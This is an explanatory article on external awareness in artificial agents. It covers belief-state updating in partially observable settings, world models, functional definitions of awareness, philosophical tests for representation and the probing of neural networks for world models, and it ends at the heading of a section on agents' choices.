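# External awareness in artificial agents: how sensing the environment differs from representing it

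## What sensing, representing and external awareness mean

External awareness is an agent's ability to keep, update and use information about its surroundings, including parts it is not currently sensing, to guide what it does. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in input and acts, such as a warehouse robot, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that operates a web browser. Sensing requires only that something outside the agent changes the agent's input, so even a street lamp with a light sensor can do it. Roboticists, machine-learning researchers, philosophers and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have all written about the difference between sensing and external awareness, mostly without a shared vocabulary.

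A robot near a door can illustrate the difference between sensing and representing. The robot looks at the door, and its camera reading is "closed". It then turns to face a wall and works there for a minute before it has to choose between driving through the doorway and taking a longer route. The camera now shows only the wall, so the robot's current input doesn't help it choose. Any information it has about the door must be information it kept from earlier.

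### The door in numbers

The *state* is how the environment actually is at one moment, whether or not the agent observes it. Here the state is whether the door is open or closed. The *observation* is the input the agent receives at one moment. While the robot faces the door, its observation provides a good deal of information about the state. Once it faces the wall, its observation is equally consistent with an open or a closed door. This is called *partial observability*, meaning that the current observation does not determine the state.

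Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, used mathematics from operations research to work out how an agent should act when it can't fully observe its environment. Their example is a robot in a large office building. Its wheels sometimes overshoot, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. The simplest controller for such a robot chooses each action from the latest observation alone, without memory. The robot then does the same thing in every place that looks the same, which they call "hardly a promising approach", and in practice it tends to get stuck in loops. Some randomness helps because the robot will sometimes act differently in places that look alike. But to act really well, it needs to remember what it has done and observed.

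An agent could remember every observation in a full log, but the log would grow forever. Kaelbling and colleagues instead use a *belief state*, which is a probability for each possible state, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. If the agent computes its belief state correctly, the rest of its history adds no information about the current state, so it can discard the log. In their agent, a state estimator updates the belief state and a policy uses it to choose an action.

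Now the door. Suppose the camera is right 80% of the time, whichever way the door stands, and the robot starts at 50% for "closed". One "closed" reading arrives. If the door is closed, the chance of that reading was 0.8; if it is open, 0.2. Weighting each by the starting 0.5 gives 0.40 against 0.10, and 0.40 out of 0.50 is 0.80. A second "closed" reading gives 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.64 against 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04, and 0.64 out of 0.68 is 0.94. (This holds only if the two readings err independently. If the same shadow fooled the camera both times, the second reading adds nothing and the belief should stay at 0.80.)

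The robot then turns away for a minute, during which the door has a 0.1 probability of opening if it was closed, or closing if it was open. The door is now closed if it was closed and stayed closed, or if it was open and somebody shut it, so the probability that it is closed is 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1, or about 0.85. The robot revised its information about the door without observing it, using only the information it already had and an estimate of how often doors change.

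The general rule, in the notation of Kaelbling and colleagues, is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

where the sum runs over all the old states s. Here b is the old belief and b′ the new one. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the environment from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o once the environment is in s′. The divisor only makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum is the step the robot took with its back to the door; the factor O is the step it took while looking.

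The two steps have opposite effects. *Probabilistic robotics* (Thrun et al., 2005) says that perception tends to increase a robot's knowledge, while motion tends to lose some of it because wheels slip and environments are unpredictable. The book also counts "do nothing" as an action, since the world can change while the robot sits still. Without new sensor readings, the door belief should therefore weaken. If the same 0.1 applies every minute, it falls to 0.64 after five minutes and 0.55 after ten, close to where it started.

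Fading changes what the robot should do. Suppose that, compared with going through an open doorway, trying a closed door takes 30 seconds longer in all and the detour takes 20 seconds longer. The detour is then faster on average if the probability of "closed" is above two thirds. The robot should take the detour at one minute, when the probability is 0.85, and try the door at five minutes, when it is 0.64, even though its memory contains the same two readings both times.

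This is also why Kaelbling and colleagues don't let the agent store only its best guess. "Closed" is the best guess whether its probability is 0.55 or 0.94, but the right action may differ, and at 0.55 it may be worth going back for another look. Their framework has no separate category for actions that gather information. Every action changes the world a little and gives the agent some information, as driving into a dead end does, and the policy takes both effects into account.

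By contrast, a controller that reacts only to its current input holds no information about the door when it faces the wall. If the wall looks the same after two "closed" readings as it does after two "open" ones, the controller does the same thing in both cases, or chooses from the same odds if it is randomized. A robot with such a controller can still recover the door's state later if it parks to the left of a line after seeing a closed door and to the right after seeing an open one, then looks at the line. The information is then stored in the robot's position relative to the line, outside the controller.

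The reactive controller also goes wrong when the robot turns back to the door after its minute at the wall. If the robot takes one more reading and gets "open", the controller drives it straight at the door. The correct probability that the door is closed has only dropped from 0.85 to 0.59, so a robot with a belief state still has reason to check again.

An even clearer case is a toy corridor that Kaelbling and colleagues describe. It has four squares in a row; the third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent is equally likely to start on any of those three. Its moves succeed nine times in ten, and a failed move takes it the opposite way. The agent tries to go east and does not see the goal. Its belief for squares one, two and four is now 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. It tries east again, still does not see the goal, and the belief becomes 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent observed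 the same featureless square each time, but by combining its actions with its failure to see the goal, it went from equal odds on three squares to roughly three-to-one odds that it is at the far end.

*Class Meeting 03*, a University of Chicago robotics course page that draws on Thrun et al., describes a robot whose camera reads "open" 60% of the time when a door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. If the robot starts with a 0.5 probability that the door is open, one "open" reading raises it to 0.75. The robot then pushes the door, and a push opens a closed door with probability 0.8. This should raise the probability that the door is open to 0.95 without another camera reading. An agent's own actions can therefore be a source of information about its environment, provided it has some model of what those actions do.

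### A record of how things are, a model of how they change

The door calculation used two kinds of stored information. The 0.85 is a record about this door's current state, while the 0.1 is about how doors change. A *world model*, in the sense that matters for most debates about AI agents, is internal information of the second kind, about how the environment changes, including in response to the agent's own actions.

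Authors do not keep to this usage. In their diagram introducing a robot and its environment, Thrun et al. use the label "World model, belief" for what is plainly the record. The model of change appears a few pages later as the state transition probability, the T in the formula above. Readers who see a claim that a system "has a world model" should check which of the two the author means, because evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

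It is easy to have a record without a model, or a model without a record. A sticky note with "door closed" written on it is a record with no model. A new robot may have a good estimate of how often office doors open and shut, but no information about this particular door. But a record of something out of sight needs a model to stay accurate, and how the record should change depends on the figures in the model. If the door has a spring, so that an open door swings shut within a minute half the time and a closed one never opens, the robot's belief that the door is closed should rise from 0.94 to 0.97 during a minute of looking away. A record that is never updated is in effect a record plus a model in which nothing changes, which is sometimes good enough, and nearly always is for walls.

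In 1943, well before engineers built world models, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and try out actions on them before trying them for real. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the term "world model" back to him and points out that AI researchers have no agreed meaning for it. The paper defines a world model as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources. Its account of how an agent uses one starts from the same partially observable loop that Kaelbling and colleagues use. The true state of the environment is usually hidden from the agent, so the agent needs a belief over possible states, a way to update that belief, and a model of what its actions would bring about.

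They also require a world model to handle every kind of sensory data, at mixed sampling rates. That reads more like a specification for a system the laboratory would like to build than a definition. The door robot has only one camera and one number for how often doors change, so it would fail this requirement, yet it clearly has some information about how its surroundings behave.

The Shanghai team's distinction between two goals for a world model is more useful. Some researchers want understanding, meaning a compact internal state that captures what is there and what matters for control. Others want prediction, meaning plausible futures generated step by step, often as video. A system may track the right facts but produce poor images, or it may generate beautiful video but lose track of what is out of frame, so that a closed door is open when the camera pans back to it, though nobody has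 touched it. The team puts understanding first and treats prediction as a way to test and refine it. That order seems right for external awareness, because the difficulty is in keeping track of what is out of frame, but this is a judgement about priorities and not a result.

### Why "awareness"

Belief states and world models are engineering terms. "Awareness" has been used less consistently, because in ordinary English its meaning is so close to that of "consciousness". Researchers who apply the word to machines mostly use it functionally, to mean something a system can do with information, and make no claim about whether the system experiences anything.

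The European Innovation Council helped to establish the term "awareness" through public research funding. Its 2021 *EIC Pathfinder challenge*, "Awareness inside", called for research proposals. The Council started from the view that awareness is "much more than a sensorial sophistication", so better cameras alone would not produce it, and that no truly aware artificial system existed yet. It objected that the concept of "consciousness" is built around the individual human subject, which makes it harder to treat awareness as a measurable feature of other species, machines or groups. It asked applicants for concepts of awareness that apply beyond humans, with some account of how to recognise or measure it; a demonstration that awareness improves a technology's performance, flexibility, reliability or user experience; and an engineering approach with its limits and ethical requirements set out.

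*Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) describes eight funded projects and acknowledges that the definition of awareness "varies strongly from project to project". CAVAA deals most directly with what an agent cannot sense. Its hypothesis is that awareness serves survival in a world governed by hidden states, including unexplored places, the future, and what is going on inside other agents. VALAWAI, which works on AI that takes account of human values, describes aware systems as ones that build representations of a situation and can use them to reason about what to do and explain it. Its example is firefighters who know the layout of a burning building. METATOOL, which works on robots that invent tools, defines awareness as real-time understanding of the robot's sensory flows, with an emphasis on monitoring its own uncertainty. SymAware works on drones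 and self-driving vehicles and divides awareness into state, intent, uncertainty and risk. EMERGE studies awareness in swarms of very simple robots, SUST(AI)N in networks of sensors in buildings, and SYMBIOTIK in displays that adapt to the people reading them.

The eighth, ASTOUND, was building a chatbot based on a theory of consciousness and used "awareness" and "artificial consciousness" more or less interchangeably. Even CAVAA, although it discusses hidden states, describes awareness as the acuity of a conscious experience. So the call did not produce a common functional definition, though many of the people involved wanted one.

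Della Santina and colleagues also see a danger in defining awareness too broadly. If awareness is knowledge that something exists, as a dictionary defines it, then a drone that builds a map of its surroundings is already aware, and so are many other robots. They take this as a sign that the dictionary definition misses something. They may be right, but on a strictly functional reading, a drone that keeps a map, corrects it and navigates by it does have some external awareness. The open questions are how much it has and what it is aware of.

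In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) take roughly that view. (Deroy also co-wrote the survey of the eight projects.) They define awareness as a system's capabilities to process, store, retrieve and use information in the service of goal-directed action. The storage requirement excludes a purely reactive controller, which processes and uses its input but retains nothing once the input is gone.

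Meertens and colleagues give several reasons for dropping "consciousness". Theorists disagree about what consciousness is, which theory is right and how to extend any theory beyond humans; some think the right computations would suffice, while others think biology is necessary. These disputes may take a long time to settle, and people need to evaluate AI systems now. The word also affects the public, because attributing experience to a system can change how far people trust it and what they think they owe it. Meertens and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which about a third of participants denied that a large language model could have any experience, but people who used the system more attributed more experience to it. People also tend to treat consciousness as present or absent, whereas they readily call one system more aware than another, or aware of one thing but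 not another. Finally, engineers design artificial systems to meet demands, so the natural question is "What needs to be there for the system to do x?"

Meertens and colleagues acknowledge that external awareness overlaps with Ned Block's "access consciousness", an existing functional term for information that is available for reasoning and for guiding action, whatever it feels like. But they think Block's term still assumes a subject to whom the information is available, and a robot swarm may have no such subject. They add that a term containing "consciousness" would revive old disputes.

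The practical reasons are the strongest here. The claim that "awareness" avoids confusion is weaker, because a project funded under that heading treated it as a synonym for consciousness. The definition is also loose. Elsewhere in the same paper, awareness is the ability to selectively register and respond to changes in the environment, the system itself and other agents, and a motion-activated light does some of that. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the topic for language models and also sets consciousness aside, has the same inconsistency. It describes situational awareness in one place as keeping an accurate representation of the environment and anticipating its future, and in another as assessing and responding to context. Only the stricter wording separates awareness from sensing.

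Meertens and colleagues also distinguish awareness as a standing capacity from awareness as a passing state. The robot's 0.85 at the end of its minute is a state. Its capacity is whatever lets it reliably arrive at sensible figures for this door and others, in good light and bad. They adopt the capacity view, so a test in which the robot makes one correct decision about one door is very little evidence of awareness.

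### Endsley's three levels

Human-factors researchers had a functional notion of awareness decades earlier. American fighter pilots credited good "situation awareness" with winning dogfights, and in 1988 Mica Endsley gave the term its first formal definition. Her account has three levels. *Perception* is picking up the relevant elements of the environment and their current condition. *Comprehension* is combining them and working out what they mean for one's goals. *Projection* is predicting what they will do next. The account applies to cockpit crews as well as single pilots, and Meertens and colleagues point out that nobody takes it to imply that a crew has a group consciousness.

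For the robot, perception is getting from pixels to "the door is closed". Comprehension is linking the closed door to the route it had planned. Projection is estimating that the door will probably still be closed in a minute. Sensing alone does not reach even the first level, because a camera can register every change in the light without the system distinguishing doors from walls. Endsley's levels don't fit the robot perfectly. She was describing people, who remember the door without effort, so none of her levels is specifically for keeping track of what is now out of view. The robot's step from 0.94 to 0.85 is projection, but from a past observation to the present rather than to the future.

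Critics of Endsley's concept of situation awareness object that it is circular. Researchers explain a pilot's wrong response by saying she lost situation awareness, then cite the same response as evidence that she lost it. The objection also applies to studies of machine awareness. Defenders answer that a measure of situation awareness can fail to predict performance, so the concept can be refuted. This answer holds only if researchers count the failures, and later critics found that a favourable meta-analysis had included only positive, statistically significant correlations, which guaranteed its conclusion. To avoid the circularity with artificial agents, researchers need evidence of what the agent has stored that does more than restate how well it performed.

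*Self-awareness* is the same ability to keep, update and use information, directed at the agent's own body, position, knowledge or limits. *Social awareness* is that ability directed at what other agents know, want and intend. Researchers also divide these abilities in other ways, and the categories overlap. Thrun et al., for example, count the robot's own position, and whether its sensors are working, as part of the state it has to estimate, along with the walls and the people walking about.

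## When an internal signal counts as a representation

A *representation* is an internal condition that stands for something outside the agent, guides what the agent does and can be wrong. Ward (2026) finds in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that nearly all philosophers agree that a representation stands in for something else, but that they have no settled account of what standing in for something requires. They have proposed several tests, which give different results even for very simple machines.

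A thermostat can have a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and, at a set temperature, breaks the circuit that runs the boiler. A robot that follows light can have a light sensor on each side, wired to the opposite wheel, so that a brighter light on the right speeds up the left wheel and turns the robot right. A delivery robot might carry a floor plan on which it marks its estimated position and the doors it has found closed.

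### Carrying information and getting it wrong

A representation has to be capable of error, so correlation alone doesn't make a signal a representation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because each year's growth causes a ring, and a thermostat's metal strip carries information about temperature in the same way. Information of this kind can't be false, because a ring that formed for some other reason doesn't indicate a year at all.

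The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a signal must also have the function of indicating something in order to represent it. Feser (2010) explains the idea with a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody has pressed the button. People still take the ring to mean that somebody pressed it, because that is what the bell is for. But people gave the bell its function, and Dretske wanted a function that nobody had to assign. His candidate came from a kind of marine bacterium whose internal magnets line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this steers the bacteria down, away from surface water whose oxygen would harm them. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into that water. If the internal magnets have the biological function of indicating oxygen-poor water, the bar magnet makes them misrepresent where it is.

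Dretske recognized that the magnets in his own example could just as well have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case the bar magnet produces no error. The thermostat has the same ambiguity. If someone lights a candle under the strip, the boiler shuts off in a cold house. The strip still indicates its own temperature correctly, and this counts as an error only because the designer meant it to indicate the room's temperature. Similarly, the light follower misrepresents a sunny window if its builder put a lamp on the charging dock for it to find, but makes no mistake if the builder only wanted a robot that drives towards light. The delivery robot is a clearer case, because its plan can show a door as open after somebody has closed it.

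Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that combining correlation with function fails to produce representation, though he thought the failure pointed towards a better theory. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raised the case of a state that is wrong in the same way every time. If no object really has the colours people see, for example, colour vision would be such a state. Theories like Dretske's have difficulty allowing for this kind of error.

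Her objection matters for trained networks, because nobody assigns functions to their internal signals. The natural substitute is to treat a signal's function as whatever training shaped it to do. But suppose a robot's distance signal is always 90% of the true distance, and training has adjusted the braking to suit. The signal could be an underestimate of the distance or an accurate measurement in different units. The robot stops in the right place either way, so we can't tell from its success which interpretation is correct.

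All three machines can pass Dretske's test if their designer has the right purposes. The test is therefore a reasonable minimum for representation, but it can't distinguish sensing from external awareness, because even a strip of metal can pass it.

### Tracking one thing through changing input

Tyler Burge has a stricter criterion for representation. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he describes perception as "a sensory capacity for objectified representation", which he contrasts with merely registering information. In *Some Remarks on Perceptual Constancies* (2017), he points out that even plants register information in a way that serves a biological function. He thinks a different type of scientific explanation applies once an organism perceives.

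For Burge, the mark of perception is *perceptual constancy*, the ability to track one property of a thing while the stimulation from it changes. White paper in shade may send less light to the eye than grey paper in the sun, yet it still looks white. A plate seen from the side still looks round. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), Burge rejects Dretske's approach because biological functions explain practical success, whereas a perceptual state's job is "to get something right, not to get something done". Perception also takes little intellect. According to Schwarz's summary of Burge's book in *Review of Tyler Burge*, an organism needs no language to attribute properties to objects around it.

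The thermostat has no constancy, because a candle and a warm room bend the strip in the same way. The light follower has none either. The brightness at a sensor is the lamp's strength divided by the square of its distance, so a lamp of strength 100 at two metres and a lamp of strength 400 at four metres both give a reading of 25, and the robot does the same thing in both cases.

The robot could gain some constancy by driving one metre towards the lamp and comparing its readings before and after. The weaker lamp's reading rises from 25 to 100, while the stronger lamp's rises from 25 to only about 44. If r is the new reading divided by the old, the original distance was √r ÷ (√r − 1) metres, which gives two metres for the weaker lamp and four for the stronger. The robot can now track the lamp's distance, whatever the lamp's strength, by combining its input with its own movement.

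Adding a square root usefully improves the light-following robot, but it's hard to accept that this moves it from the same category as plants into the category of perceivers. Some philosophers have argued that Burge never adequately justifies the distinction between perception and "mere" sensation, and this example shows why that worry is reasonable. It may be better to treat constancy as a matter of degree that can differ from one property to another.

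The delivery robot has perceptual constancy if it builds its own plan. When its laser measures five metres to a wall, and then three metres after the robot has driven two metres forward, the wall stays in the same place on the plan. If someone instead typed in the plan and the robot found its way by counting wheel turns, it would have a map but no perceptual constancy. Constancy is also possible without a map, since the upgraded light follower works out the distance to a lamp in view but can discard that distance as soon as the light goes out.

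### Using information about what is gone

For external awareness, the more relevant test is whether a system can use information about something it isn't currently sensing. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, accepted that some behaviour, such as that of simple insect-like robots, may need no internal representations. They argued that other problems are "representation-hungry". Some of these involve things that are absent, don't exist or are merely possible, and others involve things with no common physical signature. For example, a ring, a cheque and a rare stamp can all be valuable, but a sensor can't detect their value directly.

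If someone puts a screen in front of the lamp, both of the light follower's sensors go dark, and nothing inside it distinguishes a lamp hidden on the left from one hidden on the right. The thermostat also has no internal state that stands for something it isn't currently sensing. The delivery robot does, so it can plan a route around a closed door two corridors away.

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors drew a finer distinction between *cued* and *detached* representations. A cued representation stands for something in the present situation, or something that a recent situation triggered, while a detached one needs no such trigger. A chimpanzee that picks a stick and carries it to a termite mound out of sight seems to use a detached representation. By this definition, a robot's record of a door it saw a minute ago is still cued, even though the door is now behind it. If the robot plans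 tomorrow's deliveries around that door, its representation is detached. External awareness needs only a cued representation, provided the robot updates it and keeps it once the door is out of view.

Critics of Clark and Toribio reply that a problem about an absent thing doesn't strictly require an internal stand-in for it. The robot that marked the door's state by where it parked supports their point, because it could deal with the absent door while storing nothing inside itself. An experimenter who wants to show that an agent remembers something has to rule out markers left in the environment.

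### The job description

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) thought philosophers had spent too much effort on what representations are about and too little on how a physical state comes to work as a representation. Under what he called the *job description challenge*, anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to explain how it serves as one in the physical system. In Ward's account of the challenge, the answer should resemble what people ordinarily mean by a representation, such as a map or a memory, without being so strict that it excludes useful cases or so loose that it includes nearly everything.

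Ramsey's main target is the *receptor*, a state that something in the environment reliably triggers. He says receptors are relays that pass causes along. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but nobody thinks its job is to represent them. Akagi (2018), in *Representation Re-construed*, describes the receptor notion as broad enough to count edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in a frog and the prey-detecting mechanism of a Venus flytrap as representations.

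Ramsey counts an element of an internal model or simulation as a representation when a system uses the model or simulation to deal with the thing modelled. He gives the example of two driverless cars on an S-shaped road. The first has rods at its sides, and when something pushes a rod inwards, the car steers the other way. The second has an internal groove with the same shape as the road. As the car moves, a rudder slides along the groove and turns the front wheels. The rods are only relays, but the groove stands for the road, and the car gets around the bends because the two shapes match.

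If somebody rebuilds the bend in a different shape, the car with the rods still gets through, but the car with the groove crashes. So a machine with a representation can do worse than one that only senses. The groove also falls well short of external awareness, because nothing that happens on the road can change it. The delivery robot has a plan that counts as a representation by Ramsey's standard and sensors that can correct that plan, and external awareness needs both.

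Nicholas Shea's reply to Ramsey is more permissive. Roughly, an internal state has content because it helps explain how a system reliably achieves some result that evolution or learning has stabilized. The state must relate to the world in a way the system can exploit, either by matching it as a map does or simply by correlating with it. Correct content then helps explain why the system succeeds, and incorrect content why it fails. A detector can therefore be a representation if the system uses its signal in the right way. Ward lists several other philosophers who find Ramsey's dismissal of receptors too quick. One of them, Rupert, thinks detectors represent when they are part of a cognitive system.

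Ward is concerned with states that direct action, and she argues that such a state represents a goal only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviour. Her example of a mere trigger is a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract. The delivery robot's "go to room 12" meets her condition because it leads to a left turn from one corridor and a right turn from another, while the thermostat's contact just switches a boiler. A similar check works for information about the surroundings. A record that a door is closed is much harder to redescribe as a relay than a signal that can produce only one response, because the robot can use the record to pick a route, estimate an arrival time or decide to look again.

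### Brooks's case for doing without

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots made of layers that all run at once, each connecting sensing directly to action. In one robot, the lowest layer avoids obstacles, another makes the robot wander, and another sends it towards distant places it can see. The robots have no central planner that receives a description of the room. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought it was a mistake to build robots the typical way, which was to turn sensor data into a model of the room, plan a route through the model and only then move. He reported that his layered robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices.

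There is a strong argument for having a robot sense the room whenever it needs information instead of storing a model of it. A model goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chair, and keeping it accurate requires recognizing objects and measuring their positions, which is harder than crossing the room. The room itself is always current and contains every detail, and the robot doesn't have to store any of it. Mistakes don't accumulate either, because a bad reading affects the robot's steering only for a moment, whereas an error in a map stays until something corrects it.

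Brooks also argued that evolution took far longer to produce animals that move around and survive than to get from those animals to human reasoning, which suggests that acting in a changing world is most of the difficulty. His robots also make it harder to justify talking about representations. An observer can say that a signal in the obstacle layer "represents" a wall, but this adds nothing to the explanation if the wiring already accounts for everything the robot does.

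A robot can do many useful things by responding only to its current sensory input, such as avoiding obstacles, following walls, heading for a light or picking up something in view. It may have to turn its head first to get that input.

But in tasks with hidden states, looking again takes time that isn't always worth spending. After its minute at the wall, the door robot assigns a probability of 0.85 to "closed". Trying a closed door adds 30 seconds to a trip, and the detour adds 20. If the robot takes the detour without looking, 15% of those trips are needless, so a perfectly reliable look would save 0.15 × 20, or 3 seconds on average. If looking takes longer than that, the robot does better to rely on its record. After five minutes, the probability has fallen to 0.64, and without looking the robot would try the door. A look would then save 10 seconds whenever the door is closed, which is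 0.64 × 10, or 6.4 seconds on average. Brooks's policy of consulting the world works well when looking is quick or the robot's record is old, and looking was quick in the offices where his robots worked.

Sometimes an agent can't get the information it needs by sensing its environment again. In the corridor of look-alike squares, the robot can't tell which square it is on, no matter how long it looks. It has to keep a record of its earlier moves and observations, because the corridor contains no trace of them.

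Brooks's robots did have some memory. In the robot with the exploring layer, obstacle avoidance could push the robot off its heading, so one component tracked how far it had travelled, and another used that estimate to steer it back on course. The estimate persists, guides action and can be wrong if the wheels slip, so it looks like a small representation of the robot's movement. Brooks objected to a central, general-purpose description of the world. His robots are good evidence that many tasks don't need one, but much weaker evidence that an agent can do without any stored information about what it can't see.

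### A definition for neural networks

The philosophers' tests are hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody labels its internal activity. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) proposed a definition that researchers can check by experiment. They illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner that a neural network steers using a camera.

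| Symbol | Meaning | In the robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the real living room, including the vacuum |
| α | the observation function, which turns the world into input | the camera |
| X | the input | the camera's images |
| Z | the network's internal activity, partway through its computation | the values in one of its layers |
| M | the model | the vacuum's place on a simple floor plan |
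| g | a simple function that reads M from Z | a probe |
| φ | the function that takes the world to the model | measuring where the vacuum is and marking the plan |
| Y | the output | commands to the motors |

A person can measure where the vacuum is in the living room and mark the spot on the floor plan. Alternatively, the camera can take a picture X, the network can turn it into internal activity Z, and the probe can read a position from Z. Z contains a model if both methods give the same mark wherever the vacuum is. The condition is φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, which means that applying the camera (α), the part of the network that turns X into Z (f₁), and the probe (g), in that order, gives the same result as the person's measurement (φ). Real networks satisfy this only approximately, and how close the match must be depends on the case.

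Without further limits, any Z that preserved the information in the picture would meet the condition, because a complicated enough g could find the vacuum itself. Li and colleagues therefore require g to come from a class of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance, usually linear ones, which take a weighted sum of the activity. The function φ must also be simple, or at least something a person can understand. Otherwise a researcher could pick any g and call whatever it produced M.

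They define a world model as a record of the current state and leave the effects of actions to later work. A network that meets their definition has information about where the vacuum is, but may have none about where the vacuum will be after a left turn.

### Ruling out what the input already contains

Even if the vacuum's position can be read from Z, the network may not have computed it. Suppose the vacuum had two laser sensors, one giving its distance to the left wall and one its distance to the back wall. Those two numbers already are its position on the plan, so the network could make the position readable from Z just by copying them. Li and colleagues therefore call a model *learned* only if no equally simple function computes M directly from X. With the camera, a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses won't give the vacuum's position once the light and the furniture vary. If a weighted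 sum of the values in Z does, the network has computed the position from input that didn't contain it in that form.

Of these tests, this one comes closest to separating representing from passing on what the agent sensed. But the mathematician Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, a long enough run of readings of a single quantity contains a distorted but complete copy of the whole system that produced it. If n numbers describe the system, 2n + 1 successive readings are enough. For example, a single reading of a swinging pendulum's angle doesn't reveal its speed, but the difference between two successive readings very nearly does. A network that holds the speed may therefore have done little more than subtract one reading from the next.

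Simple statistics about which words occur together in text also carry a rough linear picture of geography and social relations. Li and colleagues conclude that finding places and dates in a language model's activity isn't enough to show that the model learned them in their sense. When Z is much larger than X, a probe can succeed just because it has more numbers to weigh, so they suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and trying the probe again. If the probe still finds the position, little of its success is due to the network's training.

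An agent can remember its position without meeting the condition for a learned model. Suppose a robot vacuum with no camera tracks its position from its own movements, so that X is the full list of movements so far. If the list gives each movement as a distance east and a distance north, the position is their sum, which is a linear function of X, so the model isn't learned. If the list gives turns and forward distances, the network has to add up the turns to get a heading and multiply each distance by that heading's sine and cosine. No linear function of X can do that, so the model is learned. The vacuum remembers its position equally well in both cases. The condition identifies networks that have transformed their input, but external awareness can also rest on something as simple as adding up movements.

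### Ruling out what the task forces, and what nothing uses

Finding the vacuum's position in Z would be unsurprising if engineers had trained it to output its position on the floor plan, just as it would be if the input already contained that position. Li and colleagues call a model *emergent* if no simple function can recover it from the output Y. The vacuum outputs motor commands such as "forward at half speed", which don't reveal where it is in the room, so a position in Z would count as emergent. Some researchers instead use the word for something that appears suddenly during training.

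The position might also be present in Z without affecting anything. If one half of Z held the floor-plan position and the rest of the network read only the other half, a probe would find the position, but removing it wouldn't change how the vacuum drives. A *causal* model has to affect the output. In the strongest version of this requirement, M alone determines everything the network does, which Li and colleagues don't expect of anything as complicated as ChatGPT. The weaker version requires only that M determine some aspect of the output that varies, such as whether the vacuum turns left or right.

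To check for causality, a researcher changes the internal activity and watches the behaviour. If she alters Z so that the probe places the vacuum beside the sofa when it is in the middle of the room, the vacuum should steer as though the sofa were beside it. Li and colleagues give the example of an earlier network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. Fixing that neuron at one value made the network continue reviews favourably, and fixing it at another made it continue them unfavourably. The neuron didn't determine which character came next, so this internal model was causal but incomplete.

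A causal model comes close to answering Ramsey's challenge, because an intervention shows that the network uses the state. It also clarifies what counts as an error. When a researcher makes the vacuum's internal position wrong, the vacuum missteers in the way that position predicts. The same happens when a mirror causes the wrong position. A network may have such a model only for some situations, such as the kind of room it trained in, and Li and colleagues suspect that these *local* models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

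### The lookup table

Li and colleagues look inside networks because they don't think perfect behaviour proves that a network contains a model. A programmer could list every possible sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe (about 550,000, counting unfinished games) and write the resulting board next to each. A program that used this list would predict every board correctly. Li and colleagues think it would be unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game, and that seems right. The program stores the moves so far, which determine the board, but the board itself appears only when the program looks up the answer.

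Tic-tac-toe is an awkward choice for testing actual networks. Marks stay where players put them, so a weighted sum of the moves already gives the board. For example, a square has a cross if one of the odd-numbered moves went there. With linear functions, no network could therefore have a *learned* model of the tic-tac-toe board. Othello is a better game for such experiments because a move flips some of the opponent's pieces, so a weighted sum of the moves doesn't give the board.

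Defenders of behavioural tests can answer that lookup tables quickly get too big. A robot that has taken 20 yes-or-no readings has one of about a million possible histories, and after 40 readings, one of about a trillion. If an agent acts well on histories that nobody could have listed, it isn't using a table. This is a good argument against a table, but it doesn't show that the agent has a model. A network can use rough rules that work for most histories and fail on odd ones, or a partial model with such rules filling the gaps. Li and colleagues think many networks may do this, and high scores on familiar cases wouldn't reveal it.

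## What mathematical proofs show a competent agent must know

A lookup table can play tic-tac-toe well, so success at one task proves little about what an agent knows. Doing well at many different goals can prove more, because an agent that lacked certain facts about its environment would have to fail at some of those goals. Researchers have been trying to turn this idea into a theorem for more than fifty years.

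### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for a room's temperature. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a result now called the good regulator theorem. People still usually summarize it with the paper's title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system."

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than this. Under its assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must be deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this pairing of states with actions as a model of the system. But a regulator that does the same thing in *every* state is also deterministic. If leaving the boiler on all winter were the best policy, a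 switch fixed in the "on" position would count as a model of the house under their interpretation.

Francis and Wonham's 1976 internal model principle makes the requirement precise for linear control systems, but Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) groups it with results that cover only specialized cases of perfect regulation. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a theorem that would cover a much wider range of agents and show that they have a world model, not just a record of the current state.

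### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

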